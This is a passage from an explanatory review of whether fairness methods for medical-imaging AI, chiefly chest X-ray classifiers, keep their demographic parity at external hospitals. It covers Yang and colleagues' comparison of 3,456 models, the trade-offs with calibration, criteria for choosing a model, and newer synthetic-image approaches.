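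The 3,456 models cover four labels, four attributes, six algorithms, 12 settings and three seeds. The labels are "no finding", pleural effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and the attributes are age, race, sex, and sex combined with race. The algorithms are standard training, resampling, GroupDRO, MA (which averages the network's parameters over training), and two adversarial methods, DANN and CDANN. DANN is designed to remove all information about the group from the features, and CDANN is designed to do so separately for each label value.

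Yang and colleagues measured gaps in underdiagnosis, which means false negatives for the three diseases and false positives for "no finding". They compared patients over 80 with those aged 18 to 40, Black with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men.

### Parity at the training hospital

With standard training, the share of cardiomegaly cases missed in MIMIC-CXR test images differed by about 20 percentage points between the age groups. Some GroupDRO and DANN models closed this gap with an AUC that Yang and colleagues describe as similar.

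"Similar" here describes positions on a plot of each model's overall AUC and its gap, not the result of a statistical test. The Pareto front marks the smallest gap that any model achieved at or above a given AUC, and some models with almost no gap lie close to the highest AUC. When Yang and colleagues later chose models for external use, they accepted a validation AUC up to 5% below that of the best standard model. If the best standard model's AUC is 0.85, the chosen model's could be as low as about 0.81, which a hospital might not consider similar.

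The front also joins the best results from 72 combinations of algorithm and settings, so luck probably makes it look slightly better than the results a developer could expect. The pattern still held when Yang and colleagues replaced overall AUC with worst-group AUC.

Zhang and colleagues found that strong penalties lowered AUC in every racial group, which seems to contradict this result, although the two studies share authors. Those losses came from penalty weights of up to 100, whereas a front can include models trained with moderate penalties. Yang and colleagues also looked across all their models for both a small gap and a high AUC, while Zhang and colleagues normally chose by worst-group AUC alone. The studies share only some methods, and their main examples concern different labels and attributes.

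The gap in missed cases can also close if young patients' scores simply shift upwards, which adds false alarms but leaves AUC within the group unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that models with large gaps in missed cases also tended to have large gaps in false alarms, which fits this explanation.

They repeated the comparison on 32,259 skin images and 6,800 eye images. In the skin images, the gaps were already under 2 points, so there was little to correct. In the eye images, the share of retinopathy cases missed differed by 43 points between patients aged 60 to 80 and those aged 18 to 40, but by only 3 points between the sexes. Some methods narrowed the gaps with little loss of AUC. In each check, the training and test images came from the same collection.

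### Losses that AUC did not show

For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in false positives had larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. Theory predicts this conflict when disease rates differ between groups. Models with smaller gaps also had lower F1 scores and lower average precision, which summarises, across thresholds, the share of positive answers that are correct. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for pleural effusion.

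These correlations don't show how large the losses were. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) give figures for men and women in CheXpert. They removed half of the women with the disease from the data to create a large difference in disease rates between the sexes. They then trained networks to discard information about sex, either across all patients or separately among ill and healthy patients.

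| Finding and training | AUC | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema, standard | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Oedema, sex removed across all patients | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Oedema, sex removed among ill and healthy separately | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly, standard | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cardiomegaly, sex removed across all patients | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly, sex removed among ill and healthy separately | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

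The calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the average score is from the true disease rate. A gap of 0.10 could mean that the average score is correct for men but 10 percentage points too high for women. AUC fell by only 0.01, so someone who saw just AUC and the equalized-odds gap would think parity had barely worsened the model's performance. The loss of calibration might be smaller where disease rates differ less.

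Narrowing the gap between groups in one error rate can also widen the gap in another. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, balanced sampling and an adversary reduced the excess false alarms that a pneumonia classifier produced for women. But sensitivity improved more for men, so the gap in sensitivity widened, though overall performance held up.

### Accuracy carried over, but parity often did not

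Models with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR usually had a higher AUC on external images too. To see whether the same was true of parity, Yang and colleagues compared the models' gaps on MIMIC-CXR with their gaps on the external images for each of the 16 label-attribute pairs.

For pleural effusion and age, the correlation was 0.98, so a developer who picked a model with a small gap at home would also get a small gap elsewhere. But five of the 16 pairs had negative correlations, meaning that models with smaller gaps at home tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and three more had positive correlations below 0.5. The gap at home was therefore a reasonable guide for about half of the pairs.

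One of the negative correlations was −0.50, for pneumothorax with sex and race combined. Its reported p-value implies a sample of about 30 models, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.7 to −0.2. The external results for race come only from CheXpert, because the other four collections don't record race.

The Pareto front also changed. For cardiomegaly and race, models that offered the best combinations of AUC and gap on MIMIC-CXR often no longer did so on the external images.

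#### Working out which group changed

Yang and colleagues break down an external gap as follows:

gap elsewhere = gap at home + change in the first group's error rate − change in the second group's error rate.

They illustrate this with a standard model that they trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" and then tested on MIMIC-CXR. At home, the false positive rates of women and men were almost equal, with a gap of −0.1 percentage points. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men:

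−0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0.

The reported external gap is 3.2 points. Rounding could just explain the difference, and a home gap of +0.1 instead of −0.1 would give exactly 3.2. In either case, nearly all of the new gap comes from the larger increase for women. If women's rate had risen by only 0.8 points, as men's did, the gap would have stayed at −0.1. A fairness constraint on the CheXpert images would have had almost no gap to correct.

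The formula shows which group's results changed, but not why. Part of the reason may be the threshold, which Yang and colleagues set separately for each dataset by maximising F1. "No finding" is about four times as common in MIMIC-CXR as in CheXpert, and maximising F1 tends to make a classifier answer yes more readily when the label is common. This could have raised the false positive rate for both sexes. A hospital that keeps the developer's threshold might see different changes, so it should test the classifier with the threshold it plans to use.

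### Choosing a model before seeing the new images

A developer usually has to choose a model without any images from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that use only data from the training source. For each rule, they measured how much larger the chosen model's external gap was than the smallest external gap of any candidate model.

They averaged the results over 42 external settings. CheXpert accounts for 16 (four labels times four attributes). NIH, PadChest and VinDr account for eight each because they record only age and sex, and SIIM accounts for two because it covers only pneumothorax.

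The two best rules both selected the model whose features contained the least information about the group. Yang and colleagues measured this information by freezing the trained network and fitting a simple classifier to predict the group from its features. On average, these rules led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap where it was trained. Of the six algorithms, DANN had the smallest average gap at other hospitals.

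The reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, greatly overstate the strength of this evidence. With 42 results for each rule, the test could not give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴. The smaller values must come from treating 1,000 bootstrap repeats as separate observations. The 42 settings also overlap, since they share images and models. The rule is worth trying, but it needs confirmation on other training data.

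Choosing a model that relies less on group information could work because a link between group and disease at one hospital may be weaker or absent at another. A model that relies on the link would make different errors for each group there. But Yang and colleagues warn against removing all such information when sex or age truly affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer. They recommend matching the model's reliance on an attribute to its real causal effect on the disease. Race may affect disease indirectly, for example through income, and this effect can vary between places and over time. Yang and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the model to decide whether to use such information.

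#### When removing group information helps

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, give a theoretical reason for caution about removing group information from a model. They assume that a well-trained network keeps this information only if it helps to predict the label. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, the information still helps, so removing it must lose something useful. Removing it can improve results only if the link between group and label changes at the new hospital.

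In 660 training runs on medical images, researchers added different biases to one group's training data, then tested on unaltered images. An adversary helped the disadvantaged group when the bias affected how disease appeared in the images and the network could easily tell the groups apart. It helped little when the bias affected disease rates or labels, and it lowered accuracy for both groups when they were hard to distinguish. Yang and colleagues' rule is therefore most promising when a network can easily recognise the groups, as it can with sex and race in chest X-rays.

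How a method removes group information also matters. Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in both groups, and 20% of each group is ill. The shadow then appears in 24% of each group. At a new hospital, 20% of Group A and 40% of Group B are ill, so the shadow appears in 24% of Group A and 38% of Group B. The shadow now reveals something about the group, and a classifier that predicts illness whenever the shadow appears no longer satisfies demographic parity. But it still has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

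Parikh and colleagues prove this more generally. If only disease rates change, equalized odds still holds when the features are independent of group among ill people and among healthy people. They recommend removing group information separately for ill and healthy patients, rather than from all patients together, while keeping as much information as accurate and fair predictions need. Yang and colleagues found that the images themselves also differed significantly between collections, so the guarantee is only partial in practice.

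Developers can reduce the information about patients' groups in images without knowing which group each patient belongs to. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, randomly rotated, sheared, shrank and warped MIMIC-CXR images. A network trained to recognise Black patients then had an AUC of 0.826, down from 0.954. In classifiers for ten X-ray findings, the same changes reduced the average error-rate gap between age groups from 0.208 to 0.179 and between the sexes from 0.027 to 0.021, but the AUC gaps widened slightly, from 0.114 to 0.125 for age and from 0.010 to 0.014 for sex.

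### A model trained on images and reports

Some newer classifiers learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without separate disease labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one of these, CheXzero, on five collections. CheXzero was trained on data from MIMIC-CXR. On 666 CheXpert images, its AUC was between 0.917 and 0.938 for three findings, and its accuracy was comparable to or better than that of three radiologists. However, its rates of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did.

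The study also compared CheXzero with a conventional classifier that had almost the same AUC for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR (0.84, against 0.85 for CheXzero). CheXzero had smaller gaps on the MIMIC-CXR test images, but the conventional classifier generally had smaller gaps on the four external collections. Another hospital choosing between the two by their MIMIC-CXR gaps would probably have picked the one with larger gaps on its own images.

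On PadChest, the study covered 48 findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. The share of cases missed differed by more than 5 percentage points between the sexes for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45. The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a reported 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. That interval is far too narrow for 102 cases, which would give a margin of error of roughly 15 to 20 points either way if they were split evenly between women and men. The consistent pattern across findings is better evidence of a disparity than any single gap.

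Naming the patient's group in the text prompt gave mixed results. It narrowed gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

### External tests of newer methods

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether a method for narrowing gaps also worked outside its training data. The most encouraging results come from training on artificial images. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on MIMIC-CXR and used it to make 565,154 X-rays, with far more images of smaller racial groups than the original data. They trained classifiers first on these images and then on about 66,000 real ones.

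| Test images | Real images only | Real and artificial mixed | Artificial first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |

The figures are average AUCs. Training first on artificial images also reduced the gap in missed disease by 19.3% across datasets, which would shrink a 10-point gap to about 8 points. The generator's X-ray training data came only from MIMIC-CXR, so the gains at other hospitals didn't require X-rays from those hospitals.

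In *CIPHER*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026) also generated X-rays and edited real ones to change either the disease or the patient's apparent group. They trained on CheXpert and tested on 8,347 MIMIC-CXR images. Used separately, the four ways of making images often raised AUC but didn't reliably narrow the external gaps between groups. Combining them reduced the largest AUC gap between age groups by 0.038 (35.8%) and the largest gap between racial groups by 0.028 (43.7%), while average AUC rose by 0.001.

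These reductions are relative to a classifier that already used artificial images generated from disease labels alone. The percentages imply that the age gap fell from about 0.106 to 0.068. Because this is the largest gap among seven age bands, chance probably inflates both numbers.

A method can also lose its benefit outside the training data. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) tested networks that outline the heart on MRI scans. Oversampling the smaller group narrowed the gap between ethnic groups on internal images but not on external images. Earlier work had traced most differences between the groups to parts of the image outside the heart. Cropping the images to the heart improved external results for both groups, which suggests that finding the cause of a gap can be more useful than applying a general-purpose method.

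Which model does better can also depend on the camera. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) compared two versions of a method for analysing groups that hospitals haven't recorded. The simpler version did slightly better on eye images from the original source, but the fuller one did better on images from handheld cameras, with 69.1% balanced accuracy against 66.8%. That 2.3-point difference is smaller than the reported spread of about 3 points for each result.

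External tests on stored images leave some questions open. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* points out that patient populations change over time and that doctors may not trust or use a classifier as its developers expect. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration relied on developers' own assessments and didn't require external validation. They recommend that hospitals keep monitoring overall performance, each group's results and patients' outcomes after installing a classifier.
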